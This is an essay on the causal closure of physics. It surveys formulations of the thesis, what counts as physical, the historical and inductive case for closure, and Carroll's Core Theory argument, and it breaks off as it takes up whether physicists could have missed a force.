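# The Causal Closure of Physics and the Naturalistic Explanation of Human Behaviour and Evolution

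## What the causal closure of physics says

The causal closure of physics, which some philosophers call the completeness of physics, is the thesis that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient immediate physical cause, or else physical causes fix its chances. A sufficient cause is one that is enough by itself, given the laws of nature, to bring about its effect. Closure is a thesis in the philosophy of science, but most of the argument about it takes place in the philosophy of mind. According to *Varieties of Causal Closure* (Montero 2003), if closure is true, a mind that moves a body must apparently be physical, a non-physical God who acts on the world apparently cannot exist, and it is hard to see how anyone could know about abstract objects such as numbers. Naturalistic accounts of human behaviour and of evolution usually assume closure.

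### A raised arm

David Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, traces the causes of a movement such as a student raising an arm to ask a question. The muscle fibres contract because of electrochemical activity in the nerves. That activity comes from earlier activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The activity in the motor cortex also has physical causes. Does this chain include a non-physical cause at any point?

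The student would say that the arm went up because they wanted to ask a question, but no such wish appears in the physical chain. Someone who accepts closure need not deny the student's explanation. Closure means only that no step in the physical chain needs a non-physical cause. Papineau says that one could trace the whole sequence "in principle". Nobody has yet done so, and Montero describes the existing account of what makes people act as no more than a good start.

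If physics is closed in this way, it is unusual. Biology is not closed, because a meteorite, which is not a biological thing, helped to kill off the dinosaurs. Meteorology is not closed, because burning coal and oil warms the climate. Psychology is not closed either, because sitting on a thumbtack causes pain and a loud noise interrupts a train of thought. A complete history of causes in any of these subjects soon includes causes from another subject, while a complete history of physical causes is supposed to stay within physics. But the openness of psychology is not evidence that physics is closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* points out that even if physical causes can have mental effects, it does not follow that every physical event with a causal explanation has a physical cause.

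### Building the thesis up

The simplest version of the thesis, that every physical effect has a physical cause, must first be restricted to physical events that have a cause. Some physical events may have none, and the Big Bang is the usual example.

Now suppose that activity in the student's cortex supplies only part of what is needed to contract the arm muscles, and a non-physical act of will supplies the rest. The movement has a physical cause, so it satisfies the simple version, but closure is meant to exclude such cases. This is why the physical cause must be "sufficient". A sufficient cause is rarely a single event. A match lights because of the striking, the dryness of the match and the oxygen in the room, which are enough only in combination.

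Robert Garcia (2014), in *Closing in on Causal Closure*, thinks that the requirement of a "sufficient" physical cause is still too weak. A brain event might have both physical properties and a felt quality, and move the arm only because it has both. It would be a sufficient physical cause, but its physical properties alone would not have moved the arm. Garcia therefore asks for a cause that is sufficient entirely in virtue of its physical properties. The worry goes back to Fred Dretske's example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The meaning of the words she sings has no effect on the glass.

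The word "immediate" is included to deal with a case that E. J. Lowe (2000) made prominent in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*. In it, a brain event causes a non-physical pain, and the pain causes a grimace. If causation is transitive, so that the cause of a cause counts as a cause, the brain event is a sufficient cause of the grimace. Closure without the word "immediate" is then true even though a non-physical event helps cause the grimace.

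One could try to exclude the pain as a cause by requiring a sufficient physical cause at every moment at which the effect has any cause. Lowe objects that the brain event and the pain might be simultaneous, with the brain event acting through the pain. Lowe also objects that the requirement goes beyond the evidence. Suppose researchers establish that brain activity 100 milliseconds before a movement is sufficient for it, and that a mental event occurs 90 milliseconds before. The principle then implies a second sufficient physical cause at 90 milliseconds, and another at every instant from there to the movement, even though nobody has checked for them. Lowe calls this extravagant. A physicist might find it less so, since the usual laws of physics connect the state of a system at each instant with its state at the next, but physiologists have not checked every instant. The word "immediate"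 rules out a non-physical intermediary whether it occurs after the brain event or at the same time.

Quantum mechanics is the reason for the last addition. On the standard understanding, nothing settles in advance when a radioactive atom will decay, so the decay has no sufficient cause, and a thesis about effects with sufficient causes does not cover it. Montero remarks that this might leave out a large part of the world, perhaps all of it. Defenders of closure therefore add that where physical causes do not determine what happens, they determine how likely each outcome is.

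This may look like an opening for the will, which could tip the quantum events in the brain one way or the other. Papineau argues that it is not. Take an atom with a 50 per cent chance of decaying within the hour. If an act of will could raise the chance to 60 per cent, then the atom's physical circumstances did not fix it at 50, and closure is false. Put generally, let P be the complete physical circumstances, E a possible effect and M any non-physical event. Closure then implies that

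probability of E given P and M = probability of E given P.

If a will doesn't change any such probabilities, it presumably doesn't change what happens. Montero cautions, however, that if quantum events are purely random, so that nothing causes them in any sense, even the version of closure stated in terms of chances may fail to cover them.

Sophie Gibb, in *The Causal Closure Principle*, doubts the idea of a sufficient cause for reasons unrelated to quantum mechanics. Suppose someone throws a rock at a vase behind a barrier, someone else presses a button that blows up the barrier, and the rock breaks the vase. On many theories of causation, a cause has to transfer something, such as energy, to its effect. Pressing the button removed an obstacle but transferred nothing to the vase, so on these theories it did not cause the breakage. The events that did cause it (the rock's momentum, the vase's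 fragility) were not sufficient, because the vase would have survived if no one had pressed the button. Gibb uses this result to argue that non-physical mental events could enable a movement without causing it.

A defender of closure can answer by talking about laws instead of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), addressing a different difficulty, suggests restating closure as the claim that earlier physical circumstances determine every physical effect, or its chances, by law. The button-press is one of those circumstances whether or not it counts as a cause. Because physical circumstances already determine the effect or its chances, they leave nothing for a non-physical enabler to contribute. However, closure restated this way is no longer, strictly speaking, a thesis about causes.

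### Weak and strong versions

Writers on causal closure have not agreed on one wording of the principle. Lowe collected five versions and complained that physicalists were not more exact about a principle so central to their position. Gibb lists nine, including two that are not equivalent but come from the same book by Jaegwon Kim, the philosopher who did most to shape the recent debate. Kim's weak form is that a physical event with a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time. His strong form is that no non-physical event ever causes a physical event.

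The weak and strong forms differ over effects that have more than one cause. If a bullet and a bolt of lightning strike a man at the same instant, and either would have killed him, his death is overdetermined, meaning that it has two separate causes, each sufficient without the other. The weak form allows every arm movement to be overdetermined in this way, with a brain and a soul each a sufficient cause. The strong form rules this out. Montero also distinguishes a two-way version, drawn from another remark of Kim's, on which no causal chain crosses between the physical and the non-physical in either direction, so a punch in the gut could not hurt a non-physical soul.

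| Version | Content | What a non-physical mind could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause | Act as a link between brain and muscle |
| Timed | It has such a cause at every moment at which it has any cause | Act as a simultaneous link, or as a redundant second cause |
| Immediate | The sufficient physical cause acts through no non-physical go-between | Act as a redundant second cause |
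| Strong | Only physical events cause physical events | Undergo effects of the brain without acting back |
| Two-way | No causal chain joins the physical and the non-physical | Nothing that involves a body |

Adopting the strong form of closure creates a problem for what philosophers call the causal argument. That argument combines closure with two other premises, that behaviour has mental causes and that it is not routinely caused twice over, and concludes that the mental causes are physical. As Lowe observes, the strong form makes the premise about double causation unnecessary. The argument then rests on the premise that behaviour has mental causes, which a dualist already accepts, and on strong closure, which merely denies what the dualist believes.

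Garcia also distinguishes a domain version of closure from a level version. In the domain version, the whole physical realm is closed, including baseballs and brains as well as quarks. In the level version, one level of it is closed, usually the microscopic one, meaning that every microscopic effect has a direct cause that produces it entirely through microscopic properties. Garcia thinks the domain version is too sweeping for evidence to support, since it covers every physical event of any size in the history of the universe. The level version is more modest, but it makes the causal role of larger objects puzzling. If a baseball has powers beyond those of its particles, and the microscopic level is closed, those powers never affect a particle. If causing something means passing energy to it, energy can pass from the particles to the baseball but never back. Anyone who grants baseballs new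 powers also has little basis for denying them to minds. If the baseball has no such powers, it may be unclear what it adds to the particles.

These puzzles trouble only someone who thinks the baseball is more than its particles suitably arranged. Otherwise, as Garcia grants, the level version and the domain version are equivalent. Either way, the microscopic version is strong enough for human behaviour. An arm cannot go up while its atoms stay down, so if microscopic causes are sufficient for where the atoms go, they are sufficient for the arm's movement.

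### Is closure just physicalism over again?

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or consists wholly of the physical. In *No Good Arguments for Causal Closure*, Keith Buhler (2020) examines five formulations of closure, most of which correct a fault in the one before. He concludes that more precise formulations come closer to physicalism itself, which makes them useless as reasons for believing it, while looser ones are more likely to be compatible with non-physical causes.

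Justin Tiehen, in *Grounding Causal Closure*, makes a related point with unicorns. Because unicorns do not exist, every physical event that has a cause has a cause that is not a unicorn. This closure principle is true, but it is useless against a believer in unicorns, because the only way to know it is to know already that unicorns do not exist. Tiehen is a physicalist and accepts the causal closure of physics, but he thinks people are justified in believing it only because they are already justified in believing physicalism.

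Alyssa Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, answers an earlier argument by Tiehen along these lines. She accepts that physicalism entails closure, because if every event is physical then every cause is too, but she argues that physicalism does not explain closure. On her account, closure holds because of the structure of the physical laws, and the support for it came from progress in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience.

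Buhler's charge is fair against the strong form, but not against the version with "sufficient" and "immediate" in it, which is precise enough and which committed dualists have accepted. Leibniz believed that mind and body were separate things and that bodies move entirely through physical causes. He concluded that the mind does not move the body, and only appears to because God arranged for the two to keep in step. Since Leibniz could hold this version of closure, it is not physicalism under another name. Tiehen's question of whether anyone has grounds for closure that do not rely on physicalism remains open, and the answer depends on what physicists and physiologists have found rather than on more careful definitions.

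### What closure leaves open

Closure and determinism do not imply each other. A world in which every atom decays by chance can be closed, as long as physical circumstances fix the probabilities. Many nineteenth-century thinkers believed in special mental forces that obeyed strict laws. If such forces existed, the world could be deterministic but not closed, because some of the causes of people's muscle movements would not be physical.

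Closure also does not imply that everything is physical, because it concerns only how physical effects come about. Things without physical effects are outside its scope. These may include numbers and perhaps moral facts. Montero gives the example of invisible fairies, which influence nothing and could, for all anybody knows, exist.

Closure does not settle whether mental properties reduce to physical ones. An android or an alien might think of the square root of two without having anything like a human brain, which makes it implausible that this thought is identical with any one physical property. Many physicalists conclude that mental properties supervene on physical ones without being identical to them. This means that there can be no mental difference without some physical difference, but the same thought can have different physical bases in different creatures. On this view, called non-reductive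 physicalism, closure is true and psychology still has its own kinds. Philosophers disagree about whether this combination is stable. Gibb argues in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Problem of Strong Closure* that recent attempts to find better arguments for closure, if they succeed, establish a much stronger principle, which raises new difficulties for the non-reductive view.

### What counts as physical

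The discussion so far relies on the word "physical", and the philosopher Carl Hempel saw a difficulty with it. Balázs Gyenis (2025) points out in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* that Hempel was arguing against the claim that the language of physics could serve as a single language for all of science. Later philosophers used his argument against physicalism as a view of what exists, and it also applies to closure.

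If "physical" means whatever today's physics recognises, closure is probably false. Physicists have had to add new fundamental things to their theories before and will very likely do so again, and under this definition a newly discovered particle would be a non-physical cause. If "physical" instead means whatever an ideal, finished physics would recognise, nobody knows what closure amounts to, because nobody knows what that physics would contain. It might even include minds. The physicist Eugene Wigner proposed that acts of consciousness make quantum systems settle into definite states. If he is right, physics could be complete with consciousness among its basic ingredients, and Montero points out that dualists could accept such a physics.

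Papineau replies by offering three other meanings. "Physical" can mean neither essentially mental nor essentially biological. A particle discovered next week would then count as physical, and closure would still be informative, since it implies that any mental causes must be identical with causes that one could pick out without using mental terms. More narrowly, "physical" can mean of the same general kind as the things in today's physics, that is, spread throughout space and time and open to simple mathematical description. Or it can mean microscopic, so that closure is the thesis that microscopic effects have microscopic causes.

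The first of these is the most useful for arguments about the mind, and Montero settles on something close to it, "fundamentally nonmental". But it is so broad that a moral fact that pushed people towards good deeds would count as physical, provided it was neither mental nor biological. Outside the philosophy of mind, the "same general kind" reading is safer. Others keep the appeal to an ideal physics but add a condition. *There IS a Question of Physicalism* (2019) surveys the options, including the proposal that "physical" should refer to a finished physics without fundamental mental properties, so that if a finished physics did include such properties, dualism would be true.

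Gyenis finds notions like "fundamentally mental" too unclear to build on and tries to do without a definition of "physical" by comparing theories instead. Any scientific theory groups regions of space and time by what can be observed in them, with two regions in the same group if the theory's successful descriptions of them are the same. In Gyenis's sense, one theory supervenes on another if any two regions that fall into different groups under the first also do so under the second. Gyenis argues that psychology and the other special sciences supervene on today's physics, which is possible even though today's physics is incomplete. Today's physics will in turn supervene on future physics, because later theories in physics have a record of preserving the distinctions that earlier ones drew, even where physicists abandoned the earlier picture of what the world consists of. Since supervenience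 is transitive, psychology will supervene on future physics too, whatever that physics contains.

This is an ingenious way to avoid both horns of the dilemma, but the resulting thesis is not closure. Every distinction made in psychology can also be made in physics, but this is a fact about two theories and does not settle what causes what. It would still be true if minds and brains ran in parallel without interacting, as Leibniz supposed. Papineau's readings are still the ones to use for closure as a claim about causes.

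### Naturalism and the views of the mind

"Naturalism" has no agreed meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this is because most philosophers like to think of themselves as naturalists, so each defines the word to fit their own views. Two senses matter here. Ontological naturalism is the view that reality contains nothing supernatural, which philosophers usually take to mean that everything in space and time is physical or consists of the physical. Methodological naturalism is the rule that scientific inquiry looks only for natural causes, whether or not anything else exists, so a religious scientist can follow it without accepting ontological naturalism. Some philosophers also use "methodological naturalism" for the idea that philosophy and science share their aims and methods.

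The main views of the mind respond differently to closure. Physicalists accept it and hold that mental causes are physical, or at least nothing over and above the physical. Interactionist dualists hold that the mind or its properties are non-physical and affect what the body does, so they usually reject closure or look for a weaker version compatible with their view. Epiphenomenalists accept closure and hold that the brain causes conscious states, which cause nothing physical; on this view, the pain of a toothache does not make anyone wince. A few philosophers hold that the brain and a non-physical mind are each sufficient to cause the same movements. Russellian monists place consciousness among the inner properties of matter that underlie the behaviour physics describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nearly all contemporary views respect closure and that few philosophers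 defend interactionism with an independently acting mind.

Closure is widely accepted, but for different reasons and as different sorts of thing. Papineau regards it as a scientific discovery that might have turned out otherwise. Kim, in a passage that Buhler quotes, describes it as both a doctrine about the world and an "indispensable methodological presupposition" of the physical sciences. One could keep the presupposition as a working rule and drop the doctrine. Others think closure is false, or hold with Buhler and Garcia that nobody has given adequate grounds for a version strong enough to matter. Some suspect that the thesis is badly posed. Tiehen, in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, draws on a view descended from Russell, according to which fundamental physics contains no causation.

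## The case that closure was discovered: history and induction

Papineau regards closure as a scientific discovery, and his main evidence is historical. He uses this history partly to answer the suspicion that physicalism is a fashion, or a commitment that naturalists adopted without argument, since it became popular among philosophers only in the second half of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers were following the scientific opinion of their day about what can move matter, and that this opinion changed more than once. If so, a well-informed person had little reason to believe in closure in 1750 but considerable reason in 1950.

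### From Descartes to Helmholtz

René Descartes held that the total "quantity of motion" in the world, the sum of each body's size multiplied by its speed, stays constant. Speed has no direction, so a car that rounds a bend without slowing down keeps its quantity of motion. As *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* explains, a mind could therefore change the direction of particles in the brain without changing their speed, and so move the body without breaking the law. According to Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, Descartes relied on this possibility and thought the mind redirected the particles in the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain.

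Leibniz pointed out that Descartes's law was wrong and replaced it with two others: the conservation of momentum, which has a direction, and the conservation of what physicists now call kinetic energy. Turning a particle changes its momentum, so another body's momentum must change to match. Leibniz also accepted the "mechanical philosophy" of his century, which held that bodies change velocity only when they collide. If those collisions obey his laws, the earlier motions of bodies determine the later ones, and the mind cannot change the direction in which anything moves.

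Isaac Newton's physics, which replaced this picture at the end of the seventeenth century, was far more permissive. Newton allowed forces such as gravity to accelerate bodies without touching them, and he set no limit on how many kinds of force there were. His followers added magnetic, chemical and adhesive forces, as well as vital and mental forces that existed only in living or thinking things. They could point out that Newton had calculated with gravity without saying what it was, and eighteenth-century physicians such as Robert Whytt treated the powers of living bodies in much the same way. Nothing in Newton's laws required these forces to be regular. The French anatomist Xavier Bichat thought that living tissue behaved too irregularly for physics or chemistry to explain it. A mental force could likewise arise whenever the mind chose, so interactionist dualism remained compatible with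 physics for about a century and a half.

Leibniz's law that kinetic energy is conserved fails in Newtonian physics, because gravity slows two bodies as they fly apart. Physicists repaired the law by also counting potential energy, which the bodies gain as they separate and lose as they fall back together. In the 1840s James Joule's experiments showed that heat is a form of energy, and Hermann von Helmholtz argued that every force in nature conserves total energy.

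The conservation of energy did not rule out vital or mental forces. A mental force could store energy and release it later, much as a gravitational field does, and the phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of that idea. But if the mind could turn a force on and off at will, nothing would ensure that energy was conserved. Papineau concludes that after Helmholtz any special force had to obey strict deterministic laws, which worried many Victorians who believed in free will. Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, names the physiologists Justus von Liebig and Johannes Müller and the philosophers John Stuart Mill and Alexander Bain among those who still believed in non-physical forces, provided that these conserved energy.

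### The end of the special forces

On Papineau's account, the decisive evidence came from physiology and molecular biology, and only indirectly from physics. From the late nineteenth century onwards, researchers learned in growing detail how cells work, including nerve cells, and found nothing that seemed to require more than the ordinary physical forces. Belief in a vital force faded because nobody found a use for it, not because any single experiment refuted it. By the middle of the twentieth century, only a minority of scientists still believed in it.

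British emergentism failed in a similar way in chemistry. The emergentists agreed that everything consists of material particles, but they thought that particles in certain arrangements acquire new causal powers, which do not follow from the laws governing the particles elsewhere. Philosophers now call this strong emergence. C. D. Broad stated the view most fully in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) and took some of his best examples from chemistry. Nobody in 1925 could work out how silver chloride would behave from what was known about silver and chlorine separately, and Broad argued that no amount of such knowledge would be enough.

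In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), Brian McLaughlin argues that emergentism was coherent and that philosophers never refuted it. Newton's laws permit forces that appear only when particles form a particular structure, and such forces can conserve energy, but they do not seem to exist. Two years after Broad's book, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind into a molecule, and they needed no force beyond the electrical ones between electrons and nuclei. Others extended the treatment to further chemical bonds, and molecular biologists later made comparable progress with living things. These advances removed emergentism's best examples, which McLaughlin thinks is why it lost its following.

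The episode helps Papineau because the emergentists had made a claim that physicists could have confirmed. If hydrogen and oxygen needed a special force to form water, the microscopic version of closure would be false in every glass of it. (Closure in Papineau's broadest sense, which excludes only mental and biological causes, would have survived.)

Arguments for physicalism multiplied in the following decades. Herbert Feigl appealed openly to closure in 1958, as did Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam. Others relied on it without saying so. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1959 that sensations must be brain processes, since otherwise laws would connect them to the physical world but they would do nothing to explain behaviour. David Lewis (1966) and David Armstrong (1968) reasoned that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and that physical states play those roles. Donald Davidson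 (1970) argued that the only laws governing behaviour connect it with physical antecedents, so mental causes of behaviour must be identical with those antecedents.

All of these arguments depend on closure. Without it, the matter in a person's arm might move because of a mental cause, with no sufficient physical cause. The arguments are simple enough that someone could have offered them in 1800, but a dualist at that time could have denied closure, and physicists would have agreed.

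### Doubts about the history

Papineau's 2001 essay on the subject covers three centuries in a few pages. *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a 2011 blog post, praises the essay but calls it quick and occasionally speculative, and asks whether anyone knows if the story is correct. A reader who was researching vitalism replied that the part about energy was quite good. Nineteenth-century writers thought of the different kinds of energy as "correlated", or interchangeable, and applied the idea to vital forces. They concluded only some time later that there was no separate vital force, which is the order of events Papineau describes.

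The early part of this history is less certain. Descartes's *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) sets aside the question of whether human minds have a power to move bodies, and the claim that he appealed to changes of direction to reconcile such a power with his law comes mainly from Leibniz. Descartes may have thought that the law did not apply where minds were at work. The link between energy conservation and determinism also needs care, because philosophers of physics have questioned whether even Newtonian mechanics is deterministic. Neither point much weakens the later stages of the history, on which the case for closure mostly depends.

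Vicente raises the more interesting problem that belief in closure has been intermittent. The Epicureans held that the world of atoms was closed. The belief reappeared with Leibniz, lapsed under Newton and returned in modern times. Neither the Epicureans nor Leibniz had a long record of successful physical explanations. Since Leibniz, people have tended to believe in closure when they also believed in universally conserved quantities, so perhaps the conservation laws persuaded them rather than the record of successes. Vicente allows for a mixed explanation, in which Leibniz had only the laws and people today also have the record.

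It is also hard to say how many people now accept closure. Papineau writes that the overwhelming majority of scientists do. Buhler answers with a 2009 Pew survey in which a majority of American scientists said they believed in God or a higher power. The survey did not ask about closure, and the two claims are compatible, since a God who established the laws of nature and then left them alone would not violate closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* report a 2013 survey of philosophers in which 56.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 27.1 per cent leaned the other way. That majority is smaller than one would expect if the matter were as settled as the circulation of the blood.

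### Melnyk's inductive argument

A history can explain how people came to believe in closure without showing that they were right. Andrew Melnyk turned the record into an argument in 2003, in a passage that Buhler quotes. It has two premises:

1. Physicists have found sufficient physical causes for physical effects of very many kinds.
2. They have found no physical effect that requires a non-physical cause, or that seems likely to require one.

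Melnyk infers that all physical effects have sufficient physical causes, including effects that nobody has examined and effects that researchers have examined but not yet explained. His inference depends as much on the absence of a well-established exception as on the long list of successes, because one such exception would greatly weaken the support those successes provide.

In *From Materialism to Physicalism*, Melnyk argues for physicalism using much the same evidence as the inductive case for closure. This evidence consists of ordinary textbook findings in fields such as physical chemistry, molecular biology and physiology. Physical chemists explain how chemical systems behave by describing their physical parts. Biochemists explain the structures inside a cell by describing the chemicals in them, and cell biologists explain the cell by describing those structures. Similar explanations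 continue up to organs and whole organisms. Nobody has explained a liver in terms of quarks, and Melnyk does not expect anyone to, but nobody needs to if each level is explained by the one below.

Melnyk admits that the series does not yet extend to the mind. Instead, he traces the causes of a bodily movement backwards, as Papineau does with the raised arm, to brain events that came before the decision that supposedly caused the movement. He concedes that these neural causes do not seem to be sufficient for their effects. But they explain the effects as far as anyone can without turning to microphysics, and neurophysiology textbooks mention no case in which adding an immaterial cause helped.

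The concession is large because closure requires sufficient causes. Where dualists think the mind acts, researchers have found partial physical causes and no sign of anything else. It is reasonable to infer that the remaining causes are also physical, but no one has observed this.

To accept a hypothesis, Melnyk also requires only that it be more probable than any rival of comparable scope, which could leave it with a probability below one half. This is a reasonable rule for choosing among scientific theories, but it is less helpful in an argument against dualism. If closure met only this standard, a dualist could agree that it was the best single hypothesis available and still think it more likely false than true.

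### Vicente's reconstruction

Vicente thinks the word "cause" makes the historical record hard to interpret. Emergentists draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, for instance, holds that molecules behave very differently inside a living thing than outside one, so one has to understand the whole to understand the parts. Vicente illustrates this view with a basketball team. The players do all the running and throwing, but their actions make sense only if one knows they are playing for a team, and the team determines which of their abilities they use. A list of successful explanations will not settle whether the physical causes of a pass sufficed for it or the team contributed something, because each side can describe every success in its own terms.

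Vicente therefore restates Papineau's case without relying on a loose notion of cause. In this form it depends on three claims:

- A physical effect is, or involves, a change in the energy of some body.
- To cause such an effect is to exert a force.
- Inductive evidence, some of it negative, supports the view that the forces in question are all physical.

Physicists recognise a short list of fundamental forces (Vicente counts three: gravitational, strong and electroweak). Emergentists who think that organisation adds something must point to a change in energy that these forces don't explain, and Vicente believes that they cannot. The short list alone would not be enough, because a believer in astrology could say that the planets influence people through a force that physicists have missed. The argument therefore also relies on physiological researchers, who looked inside living bodies, where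 vitalists expected special forces to act, and found no trace of them.

A dualist can still dispute the first two claims. In some collisions each body keeps its energy and only its momentum changes, so not every physical effect is a change in energy. Forces are also less prominent in quantum theory than in Newton's mechanics. Vicente considers replacing forces with conserved quantities, following the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, who developed the idea that causation is the transmission or exchange of quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge. A physical effect is then a change in one of these quantities. Since whatever one body gains another must lose, every effect seems to have a physical cause, and the possibility of unknown forces seems not to arise.

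This would make the argument neater, but it would tie closure to a disputed theory of causation. Anyone who argues by induction over physical causes must also address the view that fundamental physics contains no causes, which *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses against such arguments.

Perhaps Vicente's most useful observation is that someone arguing about the mind may not need closure at all. If physiology is what supports closure, they can use it directly and take as their premise that bodily movements have sufficient neurophysiological causes. Norman Malcolm had already used this premise in 1968 to raise a problem for desires and intentions. It is a much narrower claim than closure, and because it is specifically about bodily movements, a dualist cannot reply that physicists may have overlooked a force in that domain. Melnyk's concession about sufficiency still applies to it.

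### Buhler's objections

Buhler thinks the induction fails however one words it. He separates physical effects with known physical causes from those whose causes remain unknown. The first group includes former mysteries, such as diseases that researchers have since traced to viruses. Melnyk and Papineau argue from these solved mysteries to the unsolved ones. Buhler objects that the solved ones are not a representative sample, because scientists look only for physical causes and so find only those. They can do their work without knowing whether there are other causes, as an astrophysicist can study galaxies without knowing whether a god formed them.

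A search for physical causes can fail, which weakens this objection. If an immaterial mind pushed on the ions in a neuron, a physiologist who considered only physical causes would find the ions moving in ways that those causes did not explain. Papineau remarks that physicists in search of anomalies would then not need expensive particle accelerators, because they could look inside people's heads. Moreover, not everyone who contributed to the record assumed that it would turn out as it did. Müller and Liebig believed in special forces and would presumably have been pleased to find them.

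The sample might also be biased because researchers solve simple systems first, and new causal powers might appear only in complicated ones. Melnyk sees no reason why such powers should begin exactly where the calculations become too hard for humans. He says that if God favoured new powers, God was as likely to put them in the hydrogen atom as in the brain.

This seems right as a reply to emergentism in general, but a dualist has a particular reason to expect the mind's effects in brains, since people with minds have brains and hydrogen atoms do not appear to have minds. Success with hydrogen or liver cells is therefore weak evidence against the dualist's hypothesis. The strength of the evidence depends on how closely anyone has examined the workings of neurons, and on that point Buhler's complaint still has some force.

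Buhler next objects that the vital forces of the eighteenth century are poor stand-ins for souls, forms or God. Whytt and others thought of these forces as "quasi-physical" additions to gravity and magnetism, and Buhler thinks non-physicalists should never have adopted the idea. Its failure therefore does not count against belief in a truly immaterial mind.

But closure concerns what happens to matter. If an immaterial mind makes an arm rise when it would otherwise have stayed down, some particles in the body move differently than they would have under physical causes alone, or at least the probabilities of their movements differ. Observers could in principle detect the difference, whatever the mind consists of. The search for vital forces was a search for differences of this kind, so its failure bears on souls as well. It does not bear on a God who created the laws and acts only through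 them, but such a God would not violate closure among events in the world.

Buhler also points out that a similar induction could be made against closure. Many physical effects still have no known cause, despite long efforts to find one. One could infer that some of them will never have a physical explanation. He thinks this inference is hasty, but no hastier than the inference to closure.

The two inferences are not equally strong, however. Over the last two centuries, researchers have found physical causes for a great many previously unexplained effects, and have not established a non-physical cause for any. Also, an observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Living things are so complicated that researchers would have plenty of unsolved problems whether or not physics was closed, so the existence of such problems favours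 neither side by much.

Buhler's examples do not help him either. He lists cancer because no single causal explanation covers every case, but that is no reason to suspect a non-physical cause. He also mentions the "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of why brain activity comes with experience at all. That may be a serious difficulty for physicalism, but it is not a problem about what causes a physical effect. An epiphenomenalist can accept closure and still expect the hard problem never to be solved.

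Buhler often points out that the evidence remains compatible with non-physical causes. Melnyk answers that a defendant's fingerprints on a murder weapon are compatible with a frame-up but are still evidence of guilt.

The ancient atomists Democritus and Lucretius denied non-natural causes more than two thousand years ago, using arguments that Buhler finds strikingly similar to modern ones. If the findings of physiology justify people today in denying such causes, we still need to explain how the atomists could affirm nearly the same thesis without those findings.

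The ancient atomists could affirm closure because people can believe a true thing on poor evidence. Lucretius thought that food tastes sweet when its atoms are smooth and round, and bitter when they are hooked and tear their way into the senses. Melnyk says that, by modern standards, the science available to the old materialists was "thin gruel", though not nothing. Papineau's claim is about what the best physics of each period gave people reason to believe, and the physics of 1750 gave them no reason to side with Lucretius. The atomists do count against a lazier argument, that the evidence for closure must be good because the view is popular today. Some people found closure attractive long before there was much evidence for it, and no doubt some of its present supporters would have accepted it then.

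## The case from present-day physics

The inductive argument is weakest for the brain, where physiologists have found partial physical causes of behaviour but nobody has shown that they are sufficient. A newer argument avoids this difficulty by starting from physics. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists already know which particles and forces make up a brain and which equation governs them, so whatever a neuron does must follow from that equation, even if nobody has traced how. Carroll takes this as evidence for closure, "at least in the regime relevant to human life".

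### The Core Theory and its range

The equation belongs to the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It is a quantum field theory, so its basic ingredients are fields, which have values at every point in space and time. Particles are low-energy states of these fields. Everyday matter consists of only a few kinds of particles. Protons and neutrons form nuclei, nuclei capture electrons to form atoms, and electromagnetism accounts for all of chemistry.

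Carroll claims only that the Core Theory is correct and complete for ordinary conditions. He accepts that it leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, and that something quite different may underlie it. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues that because the Core Theory is an effective field theory, its range can be worked out from the theory itself. This is his reply to the worry that it could fail as Newton's law of gravity did. That law also seemed complete until it failed for the orbit of Mercury, and nothing in it had indicated where it would fail.

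An effective field theory describes what happens below a certain energy, called the cutoff, without assuming much about what happens above it. The relevant energy is the amount that particles exchange when they interact, not the total energy of an object. High energies correspond to short distances, so a theory with a cutoff ignores fine detail. The ignored detail still has effects, but they take a restricted form. For a simple field φ with cutoff Λ, the potential energy is

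V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the field's mass and the c's are plain numbers, which physicists expect to be neither huge nor tiny. The series is infinite, but from the fifth power of φ onwards, each term is divided by a higher power of Λ than the one before. At an energy E far below the cutoff, the φ⁶ term is weaker than the φ⁴ term by a factor of roughly (E/Λ)². Unknown high-energy physics therefore affects low-energy events only through a few measurable quantities, such as masses and charges, and corrections that are too small to matter.

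Experiments have established that the Core Theory is accurate at energies up to about 10¹¹ electron volts. The bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electron volts, and Carroll puts all the electrochemistry of living things below 10² electron volts. With E at 10² and Λ at 10¹¹ electron volts, (E/Λ)² is about 10⁻¹⁸. Brains would lie outside the theory's range only if physicists had overestimated its upper limit by a factor of more than a billion.

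The Core Theory is also local, meaning that a field's behaviour at a point depends only on the fields there and on how they vary in the immediate neighbourhood. Distant objects affect that behaviour only through the fields that reach the point. An electron in a rock and an electron in a brain therefore follow the same equation.

Carroll trusts this framework because quantum mechanics, relativity and a form of locality seem to lead to a quantum field theory at low energies, whatever the underlying theory is. The physicist Steven Weinberg called this result a "folk theorem", because nobody has proved it rigorously.

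### Could physicists have missed a force?

Perhaps the mind acts on neurons through an undiscovered field. Its particles might be present in the brain, or the field might produce a force, as magnetism does.

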